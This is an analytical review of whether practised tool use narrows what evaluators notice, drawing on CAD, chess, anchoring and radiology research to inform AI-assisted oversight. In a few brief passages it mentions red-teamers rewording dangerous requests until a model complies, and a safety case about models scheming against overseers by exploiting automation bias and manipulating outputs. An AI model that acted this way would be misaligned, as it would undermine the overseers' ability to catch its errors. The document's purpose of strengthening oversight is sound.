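# Does Tool Fluency Narrow What Expert Evaluators Notice in AI-Assisted Work?

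## What tool fluency is and what oversight asks of human evaluators

Software teams usually have one programmer read another's changes before those changes go into the product, and some teams now have an AI model read them too. Suppose a reviewer with ten years of experience opens a 400-line change and sees a list of five problems the model reported above the code. The reviewer goes to each of the five places, agrees with four of the complaints, rejects the fifth, adds a remark about a nearby variable name and submits the review. The review is decent, but the reviewer may have barely looked at 300 lines that they would have read with some suspicion if they had started without the list.

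A software reviewer may have access to a tool, have used it every day for a year, and know a great deal about software. Any of these facts could change what the reviewer notices, and discussions of AI assistance often fail to distinguish them. Tool fluency is the ability, gained through practice, to use a tool with little deliberate effort. Domain expertise is knowledge of the thing being judged, whatever tool a person uses to judge it. A radiologist on the first day with a hospital's new software has domain expertise but no tool fluency, while a technician who can work every menu but cannot read a scan has tool fluency but no domain expertise.

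### CAD, parametric models and practised use

Much of the older evidence on skilled people and their software comes from design offices, where such software has been in daily use for decades. Computer-aided design (CAD) is software for drawing and modelling objects. An engineer builds a bracket or an engine housing on the screen, in two or three dimensions, and the file then serves for discussion, for drawings and for manufacture. (Medical imaging has its own "CAD", computer-aided detection: programs that mark suspicious places on an image for a human reader. "Detection software" is a clearer name for those.)

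A parametric model is a design defined by adjustable values and rules, so that changing one value updates the whole. Davis (2013), in *The Challenges of Parametric Modelling*, gives a stricter version, in which equations express the geometry as explicit functions of a number of parameters. A small example is the curve of a hanging chain:

x = t, y = a·cosh(t/a)

Here *a* sets the shape of the curve and *t* picks out a point along it, so changing *a* moves every point. In a far more complex example, the architect Luigi Moretti showed stadium designs in 1960 that derived from nineteen parameters. Davis argues that the designer must state these relationships explicitly. Every building depends on its budget, but there is normally no formula for deriving the shape of the roof from the budget. A designer can therefore produce a variation they foresaw in seconds, but may have to rebuild the model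 for one that the rules do not allow for. Observing designers would show whether they then stop considering variations that require rebuilding.

CAD also shows why tool fluency needs a careful definition. In *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems*, Bhavnani and John (2000) separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the tool, and place strategic knowledge between them. For someone drawing three identical arched windows, task knowledge is knowing what the windows should look like, and tool knowledge is knowing which command draws an arc. Strategic knowledge is knowing to finish one window, group its parts and copy it, instead of drawing all the arcs, then all the vertical lines, then all the horizontal ones. A person can know the commands for years and still use the slow method, so years of use are a poor measure of fluency. The quick method also changes when careful checking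 is needed. The user has to do it before copying, because an error in the first window appears in every copy.

Writers on AI often use "fluency" more broadly. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses a list of 24 behaviours, including checking facts, noticing missing context and questioning the model's reasoning. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model grade users' fluency from chat transcripts, and passive acceptance of answers counted against the user. Checking and questioning are worth teaching, but a measure that includes careful checking cannot show whether practice makes people check less, because anyone who stopped checking would score as less fluent. Tool fluency in the narrow sense covers only ease with the tool. Potts and Sudhof also state that they measure skill with AI, not users' expertise in the subject.

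### What evaluators of AI do, and why their misses should differ

A code reviewer inspects a proposed change before it joins the shared code. Reviewers can learn a human colleague's strengths and weaknesses, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a language model's competence as uneven and partly random, which complicates the review of AI-written code. Scientific peer reviewers do similar work on manuscripts. Raters grade a model's answers, and developers use such grades to train the next version.

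Red-teamers probe an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour, for instance by rewording a dangerous request until the model complies, rather than checking a finished document. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back to national security and then cybersecurity. Red-teamers now include hired specialists such as security analysts and doctors, contractors on hourly pay, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. Their domain expertise therefore varies a great deal, and we should not assume that those with more of it are also more skilled with the tools.

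Plans for oversight now include AI help for all these people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval checkpoints, continuous monitoring and batch review. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use the term "amplified oversight" for the effort to strengthen human supervision with AI, even where the supervised system outperforms human experts. In one form of it, an AI assistant points out flaws to the person rating a model's answer.

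AI checkers are often more accurate than people and easier to scale. One reason to keep human evaluators, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), is that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it checks. When humans and models make different kinds of errors, combining their judgments can be more accurate than relying on either alone, which researchers call human-AI complementarity. A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still help if they are right in some cases where the model is wrong. Similarly, a second human reviewer adds little if they would miss exactly what the first one missed.

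AI assistance can weaken human oversight. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An assistant's list of suspected problems makes some errors easier to detect, but it could leave the overseer less able to identify the rest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its overseers. It lists automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by model outputs as predictable weaknesses of human oversight. If five reviewers use the same assistant, these weaknesses may lead all five to make the same mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) warns that if assistance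 leads people to reproduce a model's errors, training feedback that humans have reviewed may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Any one of these three claims could be true while the other two are false: AI tools narrow attention, heavy users suffer most, and real experts are safe.

Whether having a tool narrows attention is the easiest part to test. Researchers give similar people the same work, some with the tool and some without, and compare what they notice. They can run such an experiment in an afternoon, and most studies vary only whether people have the tool.

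To show that fluency in the tool narrows attention further, researchers would have to compare how the tool changes the attention of practised and unpractised users who know the subject equally well. Fluency might just as well free attention for the work itself. The comparison is difficult because tool skill and subject knowledge usually develop together, and someone with ten years of CAD usually has ten years of designing too. In *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, Robertson and Radcliffe (2009) asked designers separately how long they had been in the work and how constantly they used CAD. They also concede that people who like CAD may seek out jobs that involve it all day, so a difference between constant and occasional users need not come from the use. Jain and colleagues examined how the effect of assistance changes as raters gain practice, which few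 researchers do. However, this practice improves fact-checking as well as familiarity with the assistant, so either could explain a change over time.

The claim that domain expertise protects people from a tool's effects is stronger than the claim that experts find more faults, and the two are easy to confuse. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills that researchers need, makes the weaker claim, that subject knowledge lets a person detect subtle errors in AI output. Suppose an expert finds eight faults alone and six with the tool, while a novice finds four alone and two with the tool. The expert finds more in both conditions, but each of them misses two more faults when using the tool. If expertise were protective, the expert's loss would be smaller. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compares experts with novices when all of them work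 with AI, which can show who does better with the tool. A study would also need to measure their unaided work to show whom the tool harms.

### Fixation, anchoring and automation bias

Narrowed attention can come about in several ways, and three of them have names that people often swap.

Fixation is staying with an early or familiar solution when better ones are available. Robertson and Radcliffe describe CAD models that gain "inertia" as they fill with detail, so engineers resist improvements that would require too much rework. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or opinion on a later judgment. For example, a peer reviewer who would have given a paper four out of ten might give it a six after seeing that an AI did. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or missing what it fails to flag, because one trusts the machine. A radiologist might pass over a shadow, for instance, because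 the detection software didn't mark it.

Fixation doesn't require an adviser, since designers can fixate on their own first sketch. Anchoring requires an earlier value or opinion, which could come from a colleague as easily as from a program. Automation bias depends on trust in the machine, so telling reviewers how often the software fails should weaken it. An experimenter can't determine from the number of missed faults alone which of the three caused them.

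### How researchers measure what a reviewer notices

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in real work, so experimenters often plant mistakes, called seeded faults, and count who finds them. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems such as duplicated code in small programs. Detection is the share of seeded faults that a reviewer finds. Researchers also need to count false alarms, meaning complaints about sound work, because a reviewer who objects to every line will find every seeded fault.

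When reviewers use an assistant, the total number of faults they find can be misleading. A reviewer can score well on flagged faults, the ones the tool points out, by copying its list without reading the work. Narrowing would show up in the unflagged faults, which the tool leaves for the human to find.

Coverage is the share of the work, or of its faults, that one reviewer or a group comments on. For code, a researcher can count the distinct lines that reviewers comment on. Coverage is an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a page closely and have nothing to say about it, but it can be measured without seeded faults. This makes it suitable for red-teaming, where a researcher can count the kinds of harm a team has tried instead of lines.

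Reviewers can each find the same number of faults but cover more or fewer as a group, depending on how much their findings overlap. Suppose a program contains ten seeded faults and two reviewers find six each. The pair covers only six if both find the same ones, but all ten if they have just two in common. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of faults both found by the number at least one found, which gives 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Some overlap is normal because certain faults are easy for anyone to see, so the figure means little unless it is compared with the overlap between reviewers who worked unaided.

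Overlap between a person and a model calls for a similar calculation. Shi and colleagues define "opportunity" as the share of items on which the human is right and the model wrong, and "risk" as the share on which the human is wrong and the model right. An ideal selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either party has it, would score the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. They also track human accuracy separately on the items the model gets wrong, because it can fall even as overall human accuracy rises. Suppose a model judges 100 items and gets 70 right. Unaided people are right on 50 of those 70 and on 12 of the other 30, for a total of 62. With the model's help, they are right on 60 of the 70 and on 6 of the 30, for a total of 66. Human accuracy has risen by four points, but the number of model errors that people could correct has halved, and the ideal selector's score has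 dropped from 82 to 76.

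## Why a practised tool could narrow or widen attention

Psychologists developed most of the candidate explanations before reviewers had AI assistants. Their experiments used water-jug problems, chess positions, prison sentences and X-ray images, and hardly any of the participants used a tool. The results show how attention can narrow, even in skilled people. Applying them to a reviewer with an AI assistant is easier to justify for some mechanisms than for others.

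### Practice with one method

The Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set) occurs when a familiar idea comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out exactly 100. A solver can fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

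Luchins first gave people five jug problems that could all be solved by one method. The next two also had a shorter solution. For example, with jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the five practice problems. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, report these figures and object that solving a few puzzles doesn't make people experts. That limitation is useful for studying tool fluency, because Luchins changed how practised people were with a method without changing their knowledge of arithmetic, whereas at work the two usually grow together.

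Practice can also determine which solution people see. Bilalić and colleagues recount an experiment by Saariluoma in which twelve chess players looked at a position with a well-known win and two quicker ones. Ten missed both quicker wins. Half the players then practised on positions that required one of the quicker wins, and half on positions that required the other. When they saw the original position again, each group found the win it had practised and overlooked the other.

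To test stronger players, Bilalić and colleagues used a position with two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a sequence most young players learn, in which a player gives up the queen so that the enemy king's own pieces block its escape. It took five moves, while the other, less familiar win took three. They asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. None of the Candidate Masters, who rank about three standard deviations above the average player, found the three-move win. They all found it when one piece was moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

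Twelve other experts looked at both solutions and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They expected 59% of Candidate Masters to find it, and one remarked, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this". Experts' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of whether something is distracting them.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) summarises a follow-up experiment in which the same researchers tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. One group saw the position with both wins and the other the version with only the short one. Again, nobody in the first group found the short win and everybody in the second did. Players in the first group said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

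Bilalić and colleagues explain this as a loop. The player recognises the position and recalls how to deal with it. That knowledge directs the player's eyes to the relevant pieces, where the player finds more that fits, which looks like confirmation. The player is sincerely searching the board but gives only part of it much attention. The effect persists even after the longer win is removed. Players who had first struggled with both wins on the board took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the short one, while players who started with that version took 37.

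An AI reviewer's list of warnings could start the same loop. A practised user opens a warning, reads the lines around it, accepts or rejects it, and goes to the next. If this routine comes to mind as readily as the smothered mate, the user will keep looking near the flagged lines while believing that they are reading the whole file. They would then miss more unflagged faults, especially those far from any warning, and the effect would grow as the routine became more familiar. Removing the list afterwards might not help them see the file afresh.

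The quality of the familiar option also affects how long it holds attention. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 experts and 17 club-level novices one position in which the familiar move was decent but not the best, and three in which it was a blunder. Players who chose the decent move kept looking at that part of the board until they answered. When the move was a blunder, no expert and few novices chose it, and their eyes gradually moved elsewhere. An assistant whose warnings are mostly sound may therefore hold a reviewer's attention longer than one whose warnings are obviously wrong.

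### A number that arrives before the judgment

Assistants can give scores as well as lists, and a score can act as an anchor. In the best-known experiments on anchoring in professionals, reported in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals chose a sentence after hearing the length someone else had demanded. In one experiment the participants knew that the demand was random, and in another they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Their sentences still moved towards the demand, and those of experienced participants moved as much as the rest.

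In a last experiment, which looked for the cause, people who had heard a high demand thought of incriminating arguments more easily than people who had heard a low one. This fits what psychologists call selective accessibility. When people consider whether a suggested number could be right, they recall facts that support it. Even if they reject the number, those facts are the easiest to recall when they choose their own.

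Under a rival theory, scale distortion, the number changes how people use the scale but not what they believe about the case. Suppose an AI gives a weak paper six out of ten. If selective accessibility is right, the human reviewer will think more readily of the paper's strengths and may overlook faults. Reviewers will instead notice the same faults as they would have without the AI's score, but give a higher score, if scale distortion is right. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, conclude that the evidence favours neither theory. A shift in scores therefore doesn't show that reviewers missed more unflagged faults, so an experimenter also has to count the faults they notice.

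Anchoring is well established. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measured effects and found an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also found that random numbers have a reduced effect or none, which fits poorly with the result of the dice experiment. Bystranowski and colleagues list only 52 participants for that experiment, so it is limited evidence. But an AI's score isn't random, and a reviewer has some reason to take it seriously.

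Professionals' judgments do shift toward numbers that have some connection to the case. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges set damages for a serious injury. Judges who only set damages awarded $1,249,000 on average. Those who first ruled on whether the claim met the court's $75,000 minimum, which it plainly did, awarded $882,000. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, professional estate agents had an anchoring index of 67%, where 100% would mean that their valuations moved one for one with the list price.

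It is unclear whether domain expertise reduces anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues had results from 2,177 people with legal training and 6,372 without, and found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise makes a difference. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two experiments in which researchers trained some people before a visual estimation task. The trained people were less prone to anchoring. Because the researchers controlled who was trained, this is better causal evidence than a comparison of judges with students, though a training session in an experiment provides far less experience than ten years as a judge. None of these studies varied tool fluency. Practice with a tool could plausibly reduce or increase anchoring, since people may learn when the tool's scores are wrong but may also get used to agreeing with them.

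### Finding one thing and missing the next

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed a mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later scan revealed a second tumour in her left breast. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they found a sign of it that they had overlooked. They call this error satisfaction of search, in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another.

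Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, built a laboratory version of tumour search using faces. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to see and some faint, and asked people to find them all within an average of 30 seconds per picture. Sixty lay people found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but only 48% when the same picture also contained an obvious face. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 69% and 50%. The larger drop doesn't show that radiologists are more vulnerable, because the researchers had calculated that they needed about 40 of them, and faces in forests are not their speciality.

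The oldest explanation is that people stop searching too soon. The lay participants searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when a picture's only face was faint, but for 12.8 seconds when they had found an obvious face and missed a faint one. Those who tended to stop sooner after finding one face also showed a larger effect. But earlier findings conflict. In one study reviewed in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), radiologists spent as long on chest images with two abnormalities as on images with one. In another, they stopped sooner, but most of them had run out of time.

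Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations, neither of which requires people to stop searching early. Finding one item may prime people to look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage check with nearly a hundred possible targets, people missed fewer second items when the two were alike, and fewest when they were identical. Finding the first item may also use up attention and working memory. When experimenters removed an item from the display once someone had found it, people missed fewer of the remaining ones.

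These explanations lead to different predictions for a code reviewer who has just dealt with five warnings about duplicated code. If the reviewer stops searching too early, they will miss unflagged faults of every kind, and a minimum reading time should help. If the list has primed them, they may spot a sixth piece of duplicated code but miss a security hole. If their working memory is full, clearing finished warnings from the screen should help. All of this assumes that a fault the tool flags has the same effect as one the reviewer found. It could have less effect, because the reviewer hasn't achieved anything yet, or more, because a list looks complete.

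### The case that fluency frees attention

Practice with a tool could instead free attention for the work itself, and for many kinds of software it surely does. Someone who has to remember how to get from a warning to the code, or what a severity label means, spends effort that could go into reading. With practice these steps become automatic. Bryan and Harter argued in 1899 that people cannot acquire higher-level habits until the lower-level ones are automatic, and Bilalić and colleagues note that later theories of skill agree that automatic steps save time and mental effort for other parts of the task.

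If using a tool takes less attention with practice, experiments on first-day users may exaggerate the harm. These users could be missing some faults because they are still learning the tool, a problem that a month of use would remove. The working-memory explanation of missed second targets also suggests that practice helps, since a reviewer who handles warnings effortlessly has more capacity left to notice the next fault. Practised users should therefore miss fewer unflagged faults because of the tool than beginners with the same domain expertise, and might even find more than they would without it.

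Chess also offers good evidence that knowing the subject protects people from fixating on a familiar solution. When the familiar smothered mate was available, all the Grand Masters found the shorter win, as did 50% of International Masters, 18% of Masters and none of the Candidate Masters. All of these players could find the shorter win once the smothered mate was removed, so the differences show how much the familiar solution hindered them, and this effect fell steadily with skill. In four further problems, 92% of the International Masters and Grand Masters found the best move, against 69% of Masters and 35% of Candidate Masters.

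In the smothered-mate position, players who found the shorter win and players who missed it searched for about the same time, a median of 7 to 10 seconds, so the stronger players didn't simply try harder. Bilalić and colleagues think a better-organised memory let the stronger players find the second idea within those few seconds. Experts also look in better places from the start. In a study that *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* summarises, strong players looked more at the pieces relevant to the best move than intermediate players did, and the difference appeared within their first five glances.

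Sheridan and Reingold's results are less encouraging. In the position where the familiar move was decent, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it, so expertise gave no apparent protection. But the researchers didn't test whether the novices could have found the best move without the familiar one present. If they couldn't, the familiar move did them little harm, and the equal numbers don't show whether the two groups were equally susceptible. Bilalić and colleagues did require their players to pass that test, so their evidence on protection is stronger.

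Chess skill is domain expertise, though, so the strongest players' results are not evidence that tool fluency protects anyone. The argument that it does rests on the effort fluency saves. But Bilalić and colleagues also point out that automatic routines are hard to control once they have started, which is how practice could narrow attention in the first place. People also may not put the saved effort into the work. A fluent reviewer who finishes the list in two minutes instead of ten can spend the other eight reading unflagged code or can submit the review and stop. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by recording how long people look at unflagged material.

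### Ten faults and three reviewers

Even a small loss of attention to unflagged places can matter more for a group than for any of its members. Suppose each reviewer finds a certain fault with probability *p*. The chance of missing it is 1 − *p*, and if *k* reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability

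1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In a hypothetical example, three reviewers check a program with ten faults, six of them in places that an AI tool flags. Without the tool, each reviewer has a 0.5 chance of finding any given fault. With it, the chance rises to 0.8 in flagged places and falls to 0.2 elsewhere. The expected numbers of faults found are as follows.

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
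| Unaided, the six places the tool would flag | 3.0 | 5.25 |
| Unaided, the other four | 2.0 | 3.50 |
| Unaided, total | 5.0 | 8.75 |
| Aided, the six flagged places | 4.8 | 5.95 |
| Aided, the other four | 0.8 | 1.95 |
| Aided, total | 5.6 | 7.90 |

Each reviewer finds more faults with the tool, but a group of reviewers finds fewer. Three unaided reviewers already find most of the faults in the six flagged places, so the tool adds only 0.70 faults there. In the other four places, they find 1.55 fewer with it. A manager who checked each person's results would approve of the tool, and that would be the right decision if only one person reviewed each change. But even two reviewers together find fewer faults with the tool, 7.2 instead of 7.5.

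The three reviewers in the example never talk or copy from one another, but they miss the same faults because they use the same tool, which draws their attention away from the same four places. If each used a different tool that flagged six places at random, independently of the other tools, each reviewer would still expect to find 5.6 faults. Together, however, they would expect to find 10 × (1 − 0.44³) = 9.15, more than they would unaided.

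The example assumes that all faults are equally hard to find and equally serious, that nobody raises false alarms, and that reviewers find faults independently of one another, apart from the effect of the flags. Real reviews will break these assumptions. Some faults are hard for everyone to find, for example, which would lower the group's total with or without the tool. The probabilities are also invented, and modest changes reverse the result. If the tool flagged eight of the ten faults, the aided group would expect to find 8.91. With six flagged, the aided group would match the unaided group if each reviewer's chance of finding an unflagged fault were about 0.33 instead of 0.2.

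The two accounts of fluency disagree about that chance. Suppose practice with the tool freed enough attention to raise it from 0.2 to 0.35. Each reviewer would expect to find 6.2 faults and the group 8.85, slightly more than without the tool. If practice narrowed attention instead and the chance fell to 0.1, the group would find only 7.04. Each reviewer would still find 5.2, more than they would unaided, so they would have no reason to suspect a problem.

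## What surveys and field studies found about designers who use CAD

Design offices are a good place to look for effects of tool fluency because some engineers work in CAD all day and others use it only occasionally. Robertson and Radcliffe started with a small engineering team, which one of them joined. They then surveyed CAD users in 31 countries to find out whether other designers had similar experiences.

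### Inside a rocket engine team

The team's six engineers were building an experimental rocket engine with little money and under severe time pressure. Three used an advanced 3D CAD package, while the other three used a simpler 2D program and spent much less of their time on it. The researcher worked with them part-time for 12 months, doing design work that involved a lot of CAD, and later full-time for eight months on detailed design and manufacturing contracts. Robertson and Radcliffe used field notes and informal interviews to collect incidents in which CAD seemed to affect creative work, and sorted them into four effects.

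CAD greatly helped the engineers to see and explain their ideas. It worked less well in meetings, where several people had to crowd around one monitor. A detailed model also looked complete, which discouraged the group from thinking creatively about it.

Robertson and Radcliffe use the term "circumscribed thinking" for a tool's influence on what a designer tries to make. Under time pressure, the engineers sometimes chose a shape because it was easy to model, even if another would have met the requirements better. As the 3D users became more proficient, however, their shapes grew more complex, and they began to aim for perfection where something simple would have done. The researchers call this "positive" circumscribed thinking, although it can waste resources.

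"Bounded ideation" means having fewer ideas because long days of CAD work are tedious and frustrating. The engineers who did not use the advanced package came up with more ideas, and the best setting for new ideas was a small meeting with a lot of sketching. The engineers also showed "premature fixation", a reluctance to rework a detailed model, even when a change would have solved many problems or made the whole project less risky.

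The growing complexity of the 3D users' shapes is the observation most relevant to tool fluency, because it compares the same people as they got better with the tool. But they were also learning about rocket engines, and the project was moving from rough concepts to detailed parts, which may also explain the change. The difference in ideas between the two groups is harder to interpret because each had only three people. It could easily come from their personalities, which Robertson and Radcliffe describe as strong, or from their jobs.

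Resistance to changes also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's attention had narrowed. An engineer who sees a better design but rejects it because the rework would take three weeks has noticed the alternative. Whether or not the decision is sensible, it differs from never thinking of the better design. Robertson and Radcliffe use "premature fixation" for the reluctance to change, whereas the chess players never noticed the shorter win.

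A single case like this can show that an effect is possible and how it comes about, but not how common it is or what these six people would have done with different software. Robertson and Radcliffe didn't try to measure anyone's creativity, partly because doing so would have disrupted the team at a crucial time. They wanted to identify mechanisms, and used the survey to study how widespread those mechanisms were.

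### What 212 CAD users answered

The survey respondents came from personal contacts and online forums, where about one in ten people who saw the message took part. Of 255 respondents, 212 completed the survey. Eighty-eight percent had at least four years of experience, and the vast majority used CAD constantly or most of the time.

Respondents said they used CAD less, and sketches and conversation more, for early-stage designs than for mature ones. CAD was still their most frequent choice for early-stage designs. One respondent worried that modelling so early had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker".

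Just over half of respondents chose an answer describing "positive" circumscribed thinking, in which they often go beyond the requirements and aim for perfection. About a quarter said that the requirements determined their designs whatever tool they used. 19% said that the limits of the tool, or of their skill with it, affected the result, mostly mildly.

The survey question on bounded ideation was about motivation. Answers ranged from loving CAD to "CAD sucks my will to live", and 17% of respondents seemed to have periods of low motivation. Respondents weren't asked how many ideas they had, so the survey didn't test whether heavy CAD users have fewer ideas.

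To study premature fixation, Robertson and Radcliffe wrote a scenario based on an incident from the rocket project. Respondents had to design a hatch that closes automatically to keep high-pressure gas in a chamber, and a meeting had settled on an electric motor for now. Asked what they would do next, only 13% said they would immediately build a highly structured model with many adjustable values and linked files, the approach that is the precursor of fixation. The most popular answer, at 45%, was to start with a basic model and add the structure later.

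The story then continues as if everyone had built the structured model. A few weeks later, a colleague suggests a pneumatic cylinder, which would be simpler and could fail in fewer ways, but would make the work on the motor useless. Only 5% of respondents said they would argue against the change. This question drew more "other" answers than the rest, and one respondent said the choice would depend very strongly on the schedule.

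People tend to leave out these low figures when they retell the study. Robertson and Radcliffe call premature fixation a real but not a widespread problem when they report the answers, yet their conclusion lists it among the effects that are "quite widespread". *Putting the Design into Computer Aided Design* (Chester, 2010), a paper on teaching CAD, lists premature fixation as one of three effects supported by research on 255 CAD users, but omits the percentages. Chester had ten first-year students sketch over their CAD images on graphics tablets while they designed a toilet roll holder, and concluded from their comments that this reduced fixation. The exercise had no comparison group, and nobody had measured how fixated the students were to begin with.

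The 5% is not a good estimate of how common fixation is, though. In the story, a colleague has already thought of the better design, and the answer that accepts it includes the words "obviously a better idea". In the answer that rejects it, the respondent argues "strenuously" and complains about change for its own sake, and few people would like to see themselves that way. More importantly, the question describes the pneumatic cylinder, so nobody could fail to notice it. Most of the chess players who missed the shorter win would presumably have recognised it too if someone had pointed it out.

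Designers can report what they prefer, what they remember doing and what annoys them, but not the alternatives that never occurred to them. A hypothetical question also removes much of what could cause fixation, since the respondent hasn't spent three weeks on the motor and loses nothing by giving it up. Counting missed alternatives requires an experiment in which designers design something, as in the laboratory comparisons of CAD and parametric tools.

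### Constant users and experienced users

Robertson and Radcliffe also compared respondents who used CAD constantly with all the others, and respondents who had more than three years of work as a designer or draftsman with those who had less.

| Answer | Constant users (124) | Other users (87) | Over three years (166) | Three years or less (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond requirements, aims for perfection | 59% | 41% | 51% | 58% |
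| Driven by requirements | 21% | 31% | 26% | 19% |
| No sign of bounded ideation | 36% | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Argues against the better concept | 7% | 1% | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Like the inexperienced group, constant users were more inclined to aim for perfection, less likely to be driven by requirements and more enthusiastic about CAD. Robertson and Radcliffe found this resemblance puzzling and left it as an open question.

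One possible explanation is that the two comparisons measure different kinds of learning. Designers who use CAD daily learn the commands, so they can add another curve or linked dimension with little effort. Over years in the job, they also learn what happens afterwards, such as having to discard a carefully structured model when a client changes the brief. On this view, constant use roughly measures tool fluency, years of work roughly measure domain expertise, and the two affect designers in opposite ways. This would fit the worry that fluency narrows attention while expertise protects against that narrowing.

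But the numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. The gap in fixation, 7% against 1%, represents about nine constant users and one other person. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. If one of the nine had belonged to the other group, that probability would be about one in five. Robertson and Radcliffe report no such tests for these comparisons.

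The evidence for the experience gap is even weaker. About five of the 26 inexperienced respondents said that requirements drove their designs, only about two fewer than if they had matched the experienced group's rate of 26%. Robertson and Radcliffe also chose three years as the dividing line because it produced the most pronounced difference, which exaggerates chance differences.

The gap on aiming at perfection, 59% against 41%, is more solid, since chance would produce one that large only about once in eighty times. But anyone who chose this answer also agreed that they loved the power of their CAD tool and were "such a proficient user" of it. Constant users are more likely to think that about themselves, so they may have chosen it more often even if they over-elaborate no more than other people. The hatch question has a similar problem. One of its cautious answers says that the respondent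 has "been burnt in the past" by committing too early. Experienced users chose it more often than inexperienced ones, 10% against 4%, but someone in their first year at work may not have had the chance to be burnt.

Self-selection could explain much of the rest. Robertson and Radcliffe had expected constant use to wear people down, but constant users were the more motivated group. People who choose jobs with a lot of CAD may have enjoyed elaborate models anyway, and people who answer surveys on CAD forums may like CAD more than most. Constant users also reported being held back less by the limits of the tool or of their own skill, which would make sense if practice makes a tool easier to use.

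Robertson and Radcliffe also report the effects of experience and constant CAD use separately, so their results don't show whether ten years of design work protect someone who uses CAD all day.

A later and much smaller survey also suggests that experience makes designers more cautious with CAD. *Prominence of Conceptual Design with Computer-Aided Design Tools* (Nourimand and Olechowski, 2020) found that senior designers were on average more confident of their CAD skills than junior ones, but less inclined to use CAD for early concepts. Nourimand and Olechowski suggest that the seniors know better when the tool is appropriate. The seniors may also have kept habits they learned before such programs were common, and a survey taken at one time can't separate those explanations. The 28 respondents, mostly mechanical engineers, were generally happy with early CAD use. On a five-point scale, their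 average agreement was 4.75 with the claim that it makes iteration easier and 3.85 with the claim that it leads to more creative designs.

### Students with a whole design to produce

Watching people design avoids some of the problems of asking them about it. Hanna (2010), in *Design reasoning, symbol processing and dematerialised complexity*, followed architecture students as they designed a house for a site on the west coast of Scotland. They learned a 3D modelling program and a rendering program over three weeks, and could also use sketches and physical models. Of the 33 who returned a questionnaire, 12 used CAD intensively and 21 occasionally.

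The intensive users explored more, examining three ideas on average against 1.5 for the occasional users, and making 21 sketches against 9. They also produced a first plan in 16 hours, while the others took 26. We would expect these results if fluency frees attention for the design itself, and they are the opposite of bounded ideation.

It is hard to know how much of the difference CAD caused, because nobody assigned students to use it intensively, and a keen student might well both use the software more and try more ideas. The students had also only recently learned the programs. Practice may save the most effort in the first weeks, whereas any narrowing from a settled routine might take years to develop. Hanna's students and Robertson and Radcliffe's constant users could therefore each be typical of their stage of experience.

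The students' designs also reflected the operations they used. Nearly all the intensive users based their houses on ellipses and curves, which they made by sweeping, revolving and blending shapes. The occasional users mostly drew a rectangular plan and pulled it upwards. Nine of the 12 intensive users attempted very complex forms, compared with two of the 21 others. This looks a lot like the rocket engineers' drift towards complexity. Hanna counted each student's ideas but didn't measure how much those ideas overlapped. Twelve students with three ideas each could cover few kinds of house if most of the ideas were curved.

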